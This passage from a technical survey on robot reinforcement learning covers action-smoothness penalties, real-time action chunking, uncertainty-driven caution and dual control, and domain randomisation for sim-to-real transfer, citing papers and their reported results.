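Two successors to CAPS from 2026 question its use of random noise. Adding noise to a state may produce a state that the machine could never reach, for example one with a leg position that does not fit the body's speed. *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (Kwak and Hwang, 2026) therefore treats two states as similar if the machine could have reached either from the same previous state. Its method, ASAP, predicts the next action from the previous state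 and penalises the policy for departing from the prediction.

Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, drop the second penalty altogether. Their method, CATS, penalises only the difference between successive actions. The penalty starts at zero and grows steadily during training, so the policy can first learn what earns reward and then learn to do it smoothly. Averaged over five simulated tasks and two RL algorithms, this cut a measure of rapid changes in the commands by 63.2%. The results for one algorithm, SAC, on two simulated walking robots were:

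| Method | Ant: reward | Ant: roughness | Walker: reward | Walker: roughness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 3,656 | 2.29 | 4,189 | 1.27 |
| CAPS | 3,482 | 2.26 | 4,651 | 1.18 |
| ASAP | 3,588 | 1.38 | 4,466 | 0.80 |
| CATS | 4,251 | 0.56 | 4,714 | 0.42 |

The gains in smoothness are large, but most of the differences in reward are within the margin of error. The comparison may favour CATS somewhat, because Ahn and colleagues tuned its settings for these tasks but took the settings for CAPS and ASAP from earlier work.

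### Smoothness in unfamiliar conditions

All these penalties act on states that occurred in training, or on noisy copies of them. Nothing forces the policy to be smooth elsewhere.

Ahn and colleagues prove that their penalty also limits how much a policy's actions differ between two states that can lead to the same next state. The penalty pulls both actions towards the action in that next state, and so towards each other. The average squared difference between the two actions is at most twice the average penalty. But this result depends on transitions that the policy experienced in training, so it does not cover a state far from all of them.

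Random errors added to the sensor readings after training reduced CATS's smoothness advantage but did not eliminate it. On a simulated one-legged hopping robot trained with SAC, CATS was 83% smoother than the policy without a penalty when the readings were exact. With errors of up to half the usual spread of each reading, it was still 43% smoother, though its own roughness had risen more than fivefold. On the walker, the advantage fell from 67% to 34%.

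A test on a real robot arm produced a different pattern. The arm had to move its hand to a target and keep it there for one second. For each method, Ahn and colleagues chose the policy that had done best in simulation and tried it on 36 targets. They had not used domain randomisation.

| Method | Roughness, simulated | Roughness, real | Held within 5 cm, simulated | Held within 5 cm, real | Held within 10 cm, real |
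|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 4.3 | 6.1 | 88.5% | 2.8% | 8.3% |
| CAPS | 0.11 | 0.08 | 99.9% | 0% | 50.0% |
| CATS | 0.11 | 0.11 | 100% | 16.7% | 72.2% |

Without a penalty, the arm swung more than in simulation and could not stay near the target. The penalised policies remained smooth but rarely held the hand within 5 centimetres of the target. Under some of these policies, the arm may have come to rest in the wrong place. If so, the penalty replaced oscillation with idling, which is gentler on the hardware but still fails the task.

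### Switching between plans

A policy can oscillate even if each of its plans is smooth. Suppose a robot hand is midway between two cups, and either is an acceptable target. The policy predicts the hand's motion in chunks of 0.4 seconds, and each cup is five chunks away. If the policy keeps to its first choice, the hand arrives in 2 seconds. If the policy chooses again at random for every chunk, the hand moves back and forth and takes 25 chunks, or 10 seconds, on average. A real policy would probably settle sooner, because the nearer cup becomes the more likely choice as the hand approaches it.

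No unfamiliar state is necessary for this. The policy only needs two valid plans and no record of which one it has started.

Computing time makes the switch more abrupt. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) describes an arm passing above an obstacle while its network computes the next chunk. The new chunk goes below the obstacle, but the arm has moved further along the upper path by the time the chunk is ready. Jumping to the new chunk causes a violent acceleration that the training data never contained, so the switch can take the arm from a familiar state to an unfamiliar one. The arm could instead pause between chunks, but the stops and starts also differ from the demonstrations.

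Averaging the old and new chunks reduces the jolt, but if one chunk goes above the obstacle and the other goes below, their average runs into it. Black and colleagues tried averaging on a real two-armed robot in tasks such as lighting a candle and folding shirts. When they added 100 or 200 milliseconds of delay, the arms oscillated so strongly that they triggered the robot's protective stop.

Real-time chunking (RTC) makes the new chunk continue the old one. While the network computes, the robot will execute the next few actions of the old chunk, so RTC fixes these in the new chunk. It then generates the rest to fit, as an image program fills in a missing part of a photograph. In an example with 16 actions and a delay of four steps, RTC fixes the first four actions, makes the next seven follow the old plan with decreasing weight, and leaves the last five free. RTC needs no retraining. The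 robot using it worked as fast with the added delays as without them, whereas the robot that paused between chunks became steadily slower.

The drawbacks are extra computation and a stronger commitment to the old plan. Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured both in *SEAM*, using the policy π0.5 on ten simulated LIBERO tasks. Without any remedy, the motion was twice as jerky where chunks met as inside them. Their method, SEAM, nudges the start of each new chunk towards the unused end of the old one, using a simple formula that adds almost no computing time.

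| Method | Success | Jerk at seams | Time to generate a chunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 94.8% | 0.195 | 282 ms |
| Averaging | 82.7% | 0.031 | 282 ms |
| RTC | 95.1% | 0.090 | 345 ms |
| SEAM | 95.7% | 0.141 | 286 ms |

Over 1,300 runs per method, averaging gave the smoothest motion but failed more than three times as often as RTC, SEAM or no remedy, a difference too large to be chance. The small differences in success among those three could be chance.

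When Zhan and colleagues doubled the strength of the nudging, success fell to 89.5% and the seams became slightly rougher. They also describe a task in which RTC continued a grasp that had already failed. Sticking to a plan stops a robot from dithering between two cups, but it may also keep the robot pursuing a cup that has rolled away.

It is unclear how many seams are changes of plan. Datres and colleagues found hardly any situations in LIBERO's demonstrations with more than one distinct course of action, so many seams in these tests may be small mismatches within the same plan, such as a new chunk that starts a few millimetres to one side. Zhan and colleagues describe both kinds of seam but do not report how common each is.

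Part of the mismatch comes from the random numbers that such policies use to start each chunk. In *Noise-Space Attribution and Control of Chunk-Boundary Artifact*, Wang (2026) kept the observation fixed and changed only these numbers, and the size of the mismatch changed. On one task, choosing numbers that made the transitions between chunks smoother raised success from 67.4% to 79.1%, and choosing numbers that made them rougher lowered it to 53.5%. Each figure comes from only 43 runs, so the gain from smoother transitions might be due to chance.

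Whether a smoother or rougher seam worked better depended on the moment. Wang replayed runs from the same point and changed only one seam. At one point, a smoother seam raised the number of successes from 127 to 147 out of 180. At another, a rougher seam raised it from 2 to 43 out of 60. The size of this reversal is not typical, because Wang had searched for moments with strong effects, and several other candidates showed little or none. Still, the reversal shows that a sharp change can be the right action. One plausible reason is that the old plan was about to fail.

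Even with the seam smoothed, the robot's first actions after a new observation still come from the old chunk, so they do not fit what the cameras now show. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes the policy with random delays and scores it only on the actions it could still choose. This requires more training but adds no delay when the robot runs. The policy completed more tasks in simulation and on real robots.

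### When a lack of oscillation means inactivity

A policy that never oscillates may not be responding to its input. In *Dynamical Priors as a Training Objective in Reinforcement Learning* (April 2026), Subaharan trained small networks to decide when to act on a single fluctuating signal. In a task called Threshold Hover, the signal jitters around a threshold for a long time before crossing it for good. At each step, the network outputs a probability of acting, and Subaharan counted how often this probability crossed 50%.

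A low number of crossings can mean that a policy is steady or that it is inactive. A network trained with ordinary RL had no crossings in 40 runs of 100 steps, but its output hardly changed and it never committed to acting. A second network, with an extra training term that pulled its output towards a slowly changing average of the signal, responded to the signal and averaged 2.3 crossings per run. In another task, where the signal drifted upwards, the same term reduced the crossings from 5.35 to 1.63, and this reduction was a sign of steadier behaviour.

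The experiment does not show that the second network made better decisions. Subaharan recorded only the probabilities during the test, without carrying out the actions, and the results do not include task success.

Neither network had any memory, so neither could learn to tell whether a reading just above the threshold was jitter or the start of a real crossing. A memoryless policy that switches at the threshold will flip with the jitter, and it can stop flipping only by responding less. A policy with memory can use two thresholds, for example by starting to act above 0.6 and stopping only below 0.4. Jitter between 0.45 and 0.55 then has no effect, but the policy also reacts later to a real change.

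## Repeated failed actions and excessive caution under uncertainty

Memory also matters when an action fails. Suppose an arm tries to lift a bar by its middle, but one end stays on the table because the bar is heavier on that side. The arm lets go, and the camera image looks the same as before. A memoryless policy that always gives the same action for the same image will keep gripping the middle.

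A policy with information about where an object's weight is concentrated would need only one well-placed grip. Without that information, it needs a sensible first grip and a different second one if that fails, but ordinary training often teaches only the first. When wrong actions are heavily penalised, the same lack of information can make the best memoryless policy barely move.

### How limited training hides part of a task

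*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme et al., 2021) uses the example of a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters. It can look through the windows of the enclosures, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or it can read a map. In the training zoos the map is the better choice, because the policy can learn to read every training map perfectly. But it may misread the map of a new zoo, and if it reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly, it would do better to look through the windows.

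Although the map shows where the otters are, a policy that can't read it reliably is in the same position as one that has no map. Ghosh and colleagues call this an epistemic POMDP. A POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) is a task in which the current observation does not reveal everything that matters, and "epistemic" refers to missing knowledge.

Let $D$ be the training experience and $M$ an environment that is consistent with it. Each episode takes place in one such environment, with a probability that depends on how plausible $D$ makes it, and the policy does not observe which one it is. The policy's score is

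$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P(M \mid D)}\left[J_M(\pi)\right]$$

where $J_M(\pi)$ is the expected total reward in environment $M$. If the assumptions about which environments are possible are correct, this score equals the expected reward in a new situation.

The best policy for this average can differ from the best policy for any single environment. Suppose an action earns 1 point per step in 99% of the plausible environments and loses 200 points per step in the rest. Always taking it is best in 99% of them, but it loses about 1 point per step on average, so doing nothing is better overall.

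### The image-guessing task

To show the problem, Ghosh and colleagues turned image classification into a guessing game. The policy received a picture of a piece of clothing and had to pick one of ten labels. It lost 1 point for each wrong guess and could guess again, up to 20 times. They trained it on 10,000 pictures with DQN, a standard RL algorithm that estimates the value of each action.

The policy could learn the one correct label for each training picture, so it never needed a second guess in training. When shown a new picture, it either guessed correctly the first time or repeated the same wrong guess until the episode ended.

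Two simple changes improved results on new pictures. One version guessed at random after a first mistake. The other worked by elimination, trying labels in order from most to least likely. All three versions did equally well on the training pictures.

Suppose the first guess is right for 90% of new pictures. The repeating policy makes 20 wrong guesses on each of the others, an average of 2 per picture. Guessing at random after the first mistake lowers the average to about 0.9. Ruling out each label that has failed lowers it to 0.5 if the remaining nine labels are tried in random order, and further if likelier labels are tried first.

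A failed grasp usually nudges the object, so the robot rarely sees exactly the same image twice. The policy can still repeat the failed grasp if the nudge is too small to change its action. This may have contributed to the repetition loops that Yu and Qiu saw, although those policies had learned by imitation rather than RL.

### Randomness as a substitute for memory

A memoryless policy can't avoid all wrong guesses, but it can avoid repeating the same one indefinitely by guessing at random. Ghosh and colleagues show that when the guessing game has no limit on guesses, the best memoryless policy picks each label with a probability proportional to the square root of its plausibility. If one label has an 80% chance of being right and another 20%, the policy should pick them two-thirds and one-third of the time. It then makes 0.8 wrong guesses on average, compared with 0.2 for a policy with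 memory. A policy that always picks the likelier label never finishes the 20% of episodes in which that label is wrong.

The policy has to randomise at the right decisions. For example, suppose a corridor forks ten times in a row, with the exit at either the far left or the far right, and a wrong ending sends the robot back to the start. The best memoryless policy picks a side at random at the first fork and then keeps turning the same way, so half of its attempts succeed. If it chose at random at every fork, only one attempt in 1,024 would succeed. Even a 10% chance of a wrong turn at each later fork cuts the success rate from 50% to 19%. Ghosh and colleagues use a similar maze to prove that adding randomness everywhere, a common technique in RL, can fail badly.

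Their own method, LEEP, is meant to add randomness only where the training data leave the best action uncertain. It draws several overlapping random samples of the training levels and trains a separate policy on each. The final policy takes the highest probability that any of these policies gives each action, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. For example, if one policy goes left with 90% probability and another goes right with 80%, the combined policy goes left 53% of the time. Where all the policies agree, the combined policy is no more random than they are. During training, a penalty keeps each policy from straying too far from the combined one.

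Ghosh and colleagues tested LEEP on four games from Procgen, a benchmark that generates new levels automatically. They used four policies and 200 training levels per game. On new levels, LEEP clearly beat PPO, a standard RL algorithm, in three games and matched it in the fourth. When they cut the training levels of a maze game to 50, PPO ended up worse than an untrained random policy, while LEEP did not deteriorate. Part of the improvement came from using several policies, since an ensemble without the penalty also beat PPO in the maze game, though by less than LEEP.

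LEEP's final policy is still memoryless, so after a failure it tries something else only by chance. More recent methods let the policy use its own history. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) builds directly on the epistemic POMDP in offline RL, where a policy learns from a fixed set of recordings. Many offline methods penalise actions that the recordings do not cover.

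The simplest example is a choice between two slot machines, where the recordings cover only the first, which pays out half the time. A large enough penalty makes the policy always use the first machine. Without the penalty, a policy with memory learned to try the second machine briefly and then stay with the better one. Suppose it has 100 plays and uses ten to test the second machine. On average, the policy loses 4 payouts if the second machine pays out only 10% of the time, and gains 40 if it pays out 90% of the time.

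On 33 benchmark datasets, the full method, NEUBAY, performed about as well as the leading methods that use penalties, and it set records on seven. It did best on low-quality recordings, where untried actions are likely to be worth testing. For a robot, however, a penalty may be the safer choice if one wrong action can break the machine.

*Asymmetric On-Policy Distillation Learns In-Context Exploration* (2026) combines memory with an idea similar to DAgger. The learning policy first acts alone, producing a history that may include mistakes. An expert that can see the hidden state then takes over and provides the correct actions. In the guessing game, the expert would never repeat a label that had failed, so a policy that learns from such histories can learn to guess by elimination.

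### The best single action can be a small one

Repetition occurs when a policy acts as if it had the right answer. Training that does take uncertainty into account can cause the opposite problem. Let $x$ be the distance of a robot hand from its target and $u$ the command, and suppose that

$$x' = x + bu$$

where $x'$ is the distance after one step and $b$ is the effectiveness of the motor. The policy can't observe $b$. Over all the machines it might be controlling, $b$ has mean $m$ and variance $s^2$. The expected squared error after the step is

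$$\mathbb{E}\left[(x+bu)^2\right] = x^2 + 2mxu + (m^2+s^2)\,u^2$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $u$ to zero gives the best command:

$$u = -\frac{m\,x}{m^2+s^2}$$

With $m = 1$ and no uncertainty, the command is $-x$, a full correction. It falls to half of that at $s = 1$ and to a tenth at $s = 3$. For a hand 10 centimetres from its target, the figures are as follows, with the error measured as the square root of the expected squared error:

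| $s$ | Best command | Error after best command | Error after full correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 | 0 cm | 0 cm |
| 0.5 | −8 | 4.5 cm | 5 cm |
| 1 | −5 | 7.1 cm | 10 cm |
| 3 | −1 | 9.5 cm | 30 cm |

In the last row, a full correction would triple the error. The uncertainty is so large that the motor could well push the wrong way, since $b$ is negative in 37% of cases if it follows a normal distribution. If the sign is completely unknown, so that $m = 0$, the formula gives $u = 0$, and the best single action is not to move.

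The formula comes from adaptive control, the engineering of controllers that adjust to an unknown machine. *Adaptive Control* (Åström, 2018) derives it for this same machine with added random disturbances and calls it cautious control. Certainty-equivalence control instead treats the estimate $m$ as exact and commands $-x/m$. *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Klenske and Hennig, 2015) reports that this often causes large overshoots at the start or after the machine has changed.

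Only some kinds of uncertainty call for caution. If the unknown quantity is a steady wind $w$ instead of the motor's effectiveness, then $x' = x + u + w$. The best command is $-(x + \bar{w})$, where $\bar{w}$ is the average wind, however uncertain the wind is. The policy cannot cancel the difference between the actual wind and this average, and a weaker correction would not help.

### From caution to standstill

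Similarly, a memoryless policy trained on simulated motors of varying strength must have one response to each observation that suits all of the motors. Byrd, Crandell and colleagues (2025) write in *PrivilegedDreamer* that domain randomisation tends to make policies overly conservative when conditions vary widely, although they did not test this directly.

The formula suggests that ordinary variation in motor strength has only a mild effect. If the strength is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5 times normal, the best command is 8% weaker than a full correction. If the range is 0 to 2, the best command is 25% weaker, which is the largest reduction that any uniform range of positive strengths can produce. A near-standstill requires a more severe problem, such as motors that sometimes push the wrong way or penalties for mistakes that are much larger than the rewards for success.

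Ghosh and colleagues give an example in which a wrong action loses more than a right one earns. Two machines are equally likely, and each has two buttons. On the first machine, the left button earns 1 point and the right one loses 2, and on the second machine it is the other way round. Pressing either button loses half a point on average, so the best memoryless policy presses neither, even though one button on each machine always earns a point.

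The effect also depends on the reward. Suppose $b$ is either +1 or −1, and a policy guesses the sign at random at each step until it reaches the target. Each guess has a 50% chance of reaching the target, and a wrong guess doubles the distance to it. After five steps, the policy has succeeded 97% of the time, but the expected squared error has grown 32-fold because of rare long runs of wrong guesses. A reward based on squared error therefore favours standing still, while a reward for reaching the target favours guessing. Amir and colleagues used a reward that was mostly proportional to the change in distance, so a small move in a random direction would reduce the reward by almost nothing on average.

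Imitation can also make a policy act too strongly. Suppose an expert that observes the motor's strength $b$ always commands $-x/b$, and a memoryless policy learns the expert's average command. If $b$ is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, the expert commands $-2x$ or $-0.67x$, and the average is $-1.33x$. On the strong motor, this command moves the hand by $-2x$, which leaves it equally far away on the other side, so it swings back and forth forever. With the cautious command, $-0.8x$, the hand settles on both motors.

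The calculation therefore shows how training on varied dynamics can produce passivity, but not that any particular stall arose this way. It explains the connector hand's behaviour poorly, because that policy imitated an expert that did not have to infer the physics. It does not apply to Cowling's frozen arms, which were trained without randomised physics.

Caution alone usually slows a machine without stopping it. If each command corrects only a tenth of the remaining distance, a normal motor still halves the distance in seven steps. The machine can stall if these weak commands fall within a controller's dead zone or if a fault pulls against them. For the gripper that a fault kept hovering above a cup, halving the policy's correction would double its height above the cup.

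### The turn-off phenomenon

An adaptive controller can escape from caution by learning how strong the motor is, but only if it moves the machine enough to find out. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of the random disturbance in each step. If the uncertainty about $b$ follows a normal distribution, its variance after one step is

$$s^2_{\text{new}} = \frac{\sigma^2 s^2}{\sigma^2 + u^2 s^2}$$

With $\sigma = 1$ and $s = 3$, a command of size 1 reduces $s$ to 0.95. A command of size 0.1 reduces it only to 2.87, and a command of zero provides no information.

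High uncertainty can lead to small commands, which provide little information, so the uncertainty stays high. Control engineers call this the turn-off phenomenon. The term goes back at least to 1971, when Wittenmark used it in the title of a report, *On the Turn Off Phenomenon in Adaptive Control*.

This vicious circle is worse if the motor's strength changes over time, because the uncertainty then grows whenever the controller does little. *Stochastic Adaptive Control* (Ritschel, 2026) therefore recommends cautious control only for machines whose properties are constant or nearly so. A machine that drifts far from its target may restart by itself, because the command grows with the distance unless the estimate $m$ is zero.

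A memoryless policy, by contrast, has no estimate to update. It responds to each observation without using the results of its earlier actions, so it remains just as cautious however much it has moved the machine.

### A small test, then a firm action

The formula for cautious control accounts for only the next step. Over several steps, an action can be worth taking for the information it provides. The engineer A. A. Feldbaum worked this out in the early 1960s and called the approach dual control. Åström summarised it by saying that control should be "probing as well as directing".

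Suppose again that $b$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The hand is 10 centimetres from its target, and the penalty at each step is the square of the remaining distance. Standing still gives a penalty of 100 per step, or 1,000 over ten steps. A command of 1 moves the hand to either 11 or 9 centimetres from the target, for an average penalty of 101. The direction of movement reveals the sign of $b$, so the next command can take the hand to the target, and the average total over ten steps is still 101. A first command of −10 would either reach the target or double the distance, for an average penalty of 200, so the small test command is better than both standing still and making the large move.

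Random disturbances make very small tests unreliable. With disturbances that have a standard deviation of 1 centimetre, a 1-centimetre test gives the wrong sign 16% of the time, and a 2-centimetre test does so about 2% of the time. Klenske and Hennig calculated that, for a similar noisy machine with two steps left, the expected cost was lowest when the first command was either above or below zero.

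Testing helps only if the command affects how much the controller learns. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) describes a result by Bar-Shalom and Tse for machines with linear dynamics and a squared-error cost. For these machines, acting on the best estimate as if it were exact is optimal if and only if the controller's actions do not affect its remaining uncertainty. The unknown wind meets this condition. It moves the machine by the same amount whatever the command, so the controller learns as much about it by standing still as by moving. A weak motor does not meet the condition, because the controller can detect the weakness only when the motor has to push.

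The best balance between testing and acting is hard to compute. For the machine $x' = x + bu$ with random disturbances, the best command depends on only the distance, the estimate of $b$ and the uncertainty of that estimate. Åström and Helmersson (1986) solved this case numerically in *Dual Control of an Integrator with Unknown Gain*. Klenske and Hennig note that the exact solution is infeasible to compute for most other machines.

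Engineers therefore use shortcuts. Ritschel's include setting a minimum size for commands, adding small test signals and adding a term for the remaining uncertainty to the cost function. According to *Funnel control* (2023), the controller has to probe in both directions if the sign of the motor's effect is unknown. Kjellqvist's *Minimax dual control with finite-dimensional information state* gives the practical example of a controller that has to align an antenna using measurements that show the size of the error but not its direction. The proposed controller learns the sign, forgets it and learns it again as it runs.

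Control engineers also call a deliberately added test signal of this kind "dither", as in one of Åström's diagrams. On video, a useful test may look just like oscillation, but the controller uses the result of a test, so the machine should act more decisively once the test is complete.

### Teaching a policy to identify its machine

A policy can learn to test and adapt without an exact solution to the control problem. *Dual Control of an Integrator Using Neuro-Dynamic Programming* (Cervin, 1998) trained a small network to control a machine whose motor strength changed over time. The network did much better than both cautious and certainty-equivalence control.

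A policy with memory may still fail to identify hidden properties of its environment quickly or accurately. Byrd and colleagues compared several RL methods on five simulated tasks with such properties, such as the mass of a pendulum or the strength of two motors. DreamerV2, a method with memory, averaged a reward of 473. Their system, PrivilegedDreamer, adds a network that learns to estimate the hidden property from recent movements, using the true values from the simulator during training. It averaged 669, and its estimates came within 5% of the true values after a few steps. Versions without this estimator sometimes took more than 500 steps to reach an accurate value or settled on a wrong one.

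On one task, throwing a ball of unknown mass into a goal, a memoryless method scored highest, with 946 to PrivilegedDreamer's 789. Byrd and colleagues suspect that there was too little time to estimate the mass before the throw, and that small errors in the ball's predicted flight added up.

*Scouting the Dynamics Gap* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2026) includes the uneven bar from the start of this section among its tasks. Its system, SCOUT, predicts the result of each attempt and compares the prediction with what happened. If the bar tilts to the left, SCOUT uses the prediction error to update its internal estimate of the hidden physics, and the policy uses the new estimate to choose its next grip, while the network's parameters stay fixed. The training data include failed attempts by design, so the policy learns what to do after one.

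The team counted the attempts needed on five simulated tasks. Behavioural cloning took an average of 9.8 attempts to lift the bar and 11.3 to push it. SCOUT needed the fewest attempts on each task. Giving a simpler policy its earlier attempts as input, without SCOUT's prediction step, also reduced the number of attempts it needed on every task.

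## How domain randomisation works and what theory promises

A policy can learn to identify the machine it controls only if it trains on machines that differ. Domain randomisation supplies that variety by changing the simulator between episodes. If the real machine matches one of the simulated ones and the policy has memory, theory gives an upper bound on how much reward the policy loses on the real machine. Engineers can set the variations by hand, fit them to real recordings or let an algorithm widen them, but none of these methods can vary something the simulator leaves out.

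### The training loop

Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, taught a robot arm to push a puck to a target using only simulated practice. Their procedure is typical:

1. Choose which simulator parameters to vary, and a range for each. The team varied 95, including the mass of each arm segment (0.25 to 4 times its normal value) and the friction of the puck.
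2. At the start of an episode, draw a random value for each parameter from its range.
3. Run the policy in that simulator for one episode, here about four seconds, and record the rewards.
4. Adjust the network so that it earns more reward on average over many such episodes, and return to step 2.

For a small delivery drone, the choices in the first step might look like this (the numbers are made up):

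| Parameter | Range | New value |
|---|---|---|
| Mass with parcel | 0.9 to 1.3 kg | every flight |
| Strength of each motor | 85 to 100% of normal | every flight |
| Delay before a command takes effect | 5 to 30 ms | every flight |
| Brightness of the camera image | 50 to 150% of normal | every flight |
| Wind force | 0 to 1.5 N, any direction | every second |
| Error in measured speed | up to 0.1 m/s | every step |

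Most of these values stay fixed for a whole flight. Muratore, Ramos and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, say this is the most common practice but has no rigorous theoretical justification. One practical reason for it is that resizing the cubes in a stack at every step would make them lose contact or overlap, and the stack would move without a physical cause. Forces such as wind are easier to vary during an episode. In 2021 the team knew of no work that changed parameters in response to an event, such as weakening a motor after a collision.

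Engineers also usually draw each parameter independently, which makes some ordinary situations rare in training. For example, a low battery weakens all four of the drone's motors together, but with independent draws, all four fall in the weakest fifth of their range (below 88%) in only one flight in 625.

### Average reward and worst-case reward

Let $\xi$ stand for one set of drawn values and $p(\xi)$ for the distribution they come from. Training looks for network parameters $\theta$ that maximise

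$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p(\xi)}\left[J(\theta,\xi)\right]$$

where $J(\theta,\xi)$ is the policy's expected total reward in the simulator with values $\xi$. This has the same form as the epistemic POMDP score of Ghosh and colleagues. The difference is that an engineer chooses the distribution here, whereas theirs follows from the training evidence.

A worst-case objective looks instead for the policy whose lowest score is highest:

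$$\max_{\theta}\ \min_{\xi \in \Xi}\ J(\theta,\xi)$$

where $\Xi$ is the set of all allowed values. Suppose one drone policy earns 100 points on 95% of the simulated drones and nothing on the 5% with the weakest motors, while another earns 80 on all of them. The first has the better average, 95 against 80, but its worst case is 0. Average-reward training would pick it, and it would fail on every drone with weak motors.

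Worst-case training has the opposite weakness. If the range includes a single drone too heavy to take off, every policy has the same worst score, so the objective gives no basis for choosing between them. Muratore and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with adversarial training, in which a second network learns to disturb the first. Unless engineers limit the disturbances, the second network can create situations in which no policy could succeed. A compromise is to optimise a low percentile of the reward, so that bad cases count for more but one impossible case does not determine the score.

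### Randomised appearance and randomised dynamics

Muratore and colleagues trace domain randomisation to 1995, when Jakobi and others added random noise to simulated sensors and motors and arguably achieved the first transfer from a simulator to a real robot.

The current form of appearance randomisation goes back to Tobin and colleagues in 2017. They trained a network to locate objects for a robot to grasp, using only crude computer-generated images with random lighting, textures and camera positions. The images did not have to be realistic. Later projects also made object detectors more robust by covering objects in random colour patterns not found on any real object. Muratore and colleagues found no sign that impossible physics, such as negative mass, helps in the same way.

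Peng and colleagues combined randomised dynamics with a policy that has memory. A policy can learn to ignore randomised visual details such as the colour of a table, which have no bearing on how to push a puck. But friction affects how the puck moves, so the policy must either find a push that works tolerably at every level of friction or work out the friction from the puck's motion.

The puck experiment compared these options. One network had a long-term memory (an LSTM, which updates an internal summary at every step), one received its last eight states and actions, and two had no memory. The simulated tests used random dynamics for all four.

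| Policy | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm | Real trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memoryless, no randomisation | 51% | 0% | 10 |
| Memoryless, randomised | 83% | 67% | 12 |
| Last eight steps, randomised | 87% | 70% | 20 |
| Long-term memory, randomised | 91% | 89% | 28 |

On the real arm, randomisation clearly turned failure into frequent success. The advantage of long-term memory is less certain, because with so few trials it could be due to chance.

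OpenAI later proposed a stronger version of this idea. A network of limited size can't memorise a separate solution for every simulator if there are enough of them. It may then be easiest for the network to learn a general procedure for observing how the machine responds and adjusting to it. If so, wide randomisation would teach the policy to adapt, even to machines that weren't in its training. The puck results are consistent with this, but they don't show whether the network adjusted to the friction or just pushed more cautiously.

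### Setting the ranges by hand

Hand-set ranges need no real-world runs during training, though engineers often measure the machine first and centre the ranges on the result. They may still misjudge a range or overlook a parameter. Muratore and colleagues give the example of friction, which is often too low in simulators. The policy may then learn commands too weak to get the real robot moving, causing a stall.

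Peng and colleagues tested the effect of leaving one parameter out of the randomisation. Success on the real arm fell from 89% to 29% when the time between actions was fixed, and to 25% without simulated sensor noise. Fixing the masses of the arm segments reduced it less, to 64%.

If every range is very wide, the policy may learn nothing. Tiboni, Klink and colleagues (2023), in *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization*, trained policies to push a box whose centre of mass was unknown. They varied 17 parameters over their full ranges from the start, and none of the ten resulting policies learned anything useful. The policies succeeded in only 0.02% of attempts even in simulations drawn from those same ranges, so the reality gap did not cause the failure.

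### Widening the ranges during training

In 2019, OpenAI trained a robotic hand to turn a Rubik's cube using a method that starts with a single simulator, which engineers have matched to the real machine. From time to time, the algorithm sets one parameter to the edge of its current range and measures how well the policy performs. It widens the range at that edge if performance is above an upper threshold and narrows it if performance is below a lower one. For example, a drone's mass might start at exactly 1.1 kilograms, then range from 1.05 to 1.15, then vary more widely still.

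The method needs only performance thresholds and a lot of simulated practice. Tiboni and colleagues point out that OpenAI's version spent half of its training testing the policy at the edges of the parameter ranges, and that each test could adjust only one parameter. The final width of the ranges shows only what the policy can handle in simulation. For example, a drone policy that copes with masses from 0.5 to 3 kilograms has had no practice with a bent propeller if the simulator can't represent one.

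Tiboni and colleagues' own method, DORAEMON, adjusts all the parameters together. It looks for the most spread-out distribution under which the policy still succeeds often enough:

$$\max_{\theta,\phi}\ \mathcal{H}(\nu_\phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathcal{G}(\theta,\phi) \ge \alpha$$

Here $\nu_\phi$ is the distribution of simulator values, $\mathcal{H}$ is its entropy (a measure of spread), $\mathcal{G}$ is the policy's success rate and $\alpha$ is the required minimum, which the team set at 50%.

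DORAEMON predicts the success rate under a wider distribution by reweighting the runs it already has. If 1.3-kilogram drones would come up twice as often under the wider distribution, each past run with such a drone counts double. The distribution can change only slightly at each update, and if the success rate falls below the minimum, the algorithm moves to an easier distribution nearby.

The minimum can be as low as 50% because some settings may be impossible. In the team's simplest test, a cart must hold its position on a slope. If its strongest push equals half its weight, no policy can hold it on a slope steeper than 30 degrees. DORAEMON found policies that worked on all the feasible slopes without being given the limit in advance.

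The engineer has to define success. When Tiboni and colleagues lowered the reward that counted as success for a simulated hopping robot, training covered a wider distribution of settings, but the policy's performance dropped towards the new threshold. A definition that only requires a drone to stay in the air could accept a policy that just hovers. In two other simulated tasks, performance declined late in training, probably because the training included settings that were too hard or impossible.

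In the box-pushing task, the team also tried a method called LSDR, which shifts its training distribution to improve average performance over a preset range. These were the success rates in simulation and in 30 real attempts per method:

| Method | Simulation | Real arm |
|---|---|---|
| No randomisation | 15% | 13% |
| Full ranges from the start | 0.02% | 0% |
| OpenAI's widening | 30% | 27% |
| LSDR | 38% | 47% |
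| DORAEMON | 67% | 60% |

DORAEMON had only four more successes than LSDR on the real arm, which could be chance. Its lead over training on the full ranges from the start is far too large to be chance, and suggests that the order in which a policy is trained on variations can matter as much as their extent. The policy also appeared to adapt in one real run, where the arm touched the box lightly, revealing that its weight was off-centre, and then promptly moved the gripper to compensate.

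### Concentrating on informative settings

A policy learns more from some simulator settings than from others. *Active Domain Randomization* (Mehta, Diaz and colleagues, 2019) used a simulated spacecraft that has to land softly, with engine strengths between 8 and 20. Weak engines make landing harder. Training only on strengths from 8 to 11 gave better results across the whole range than training on all strengths equally.

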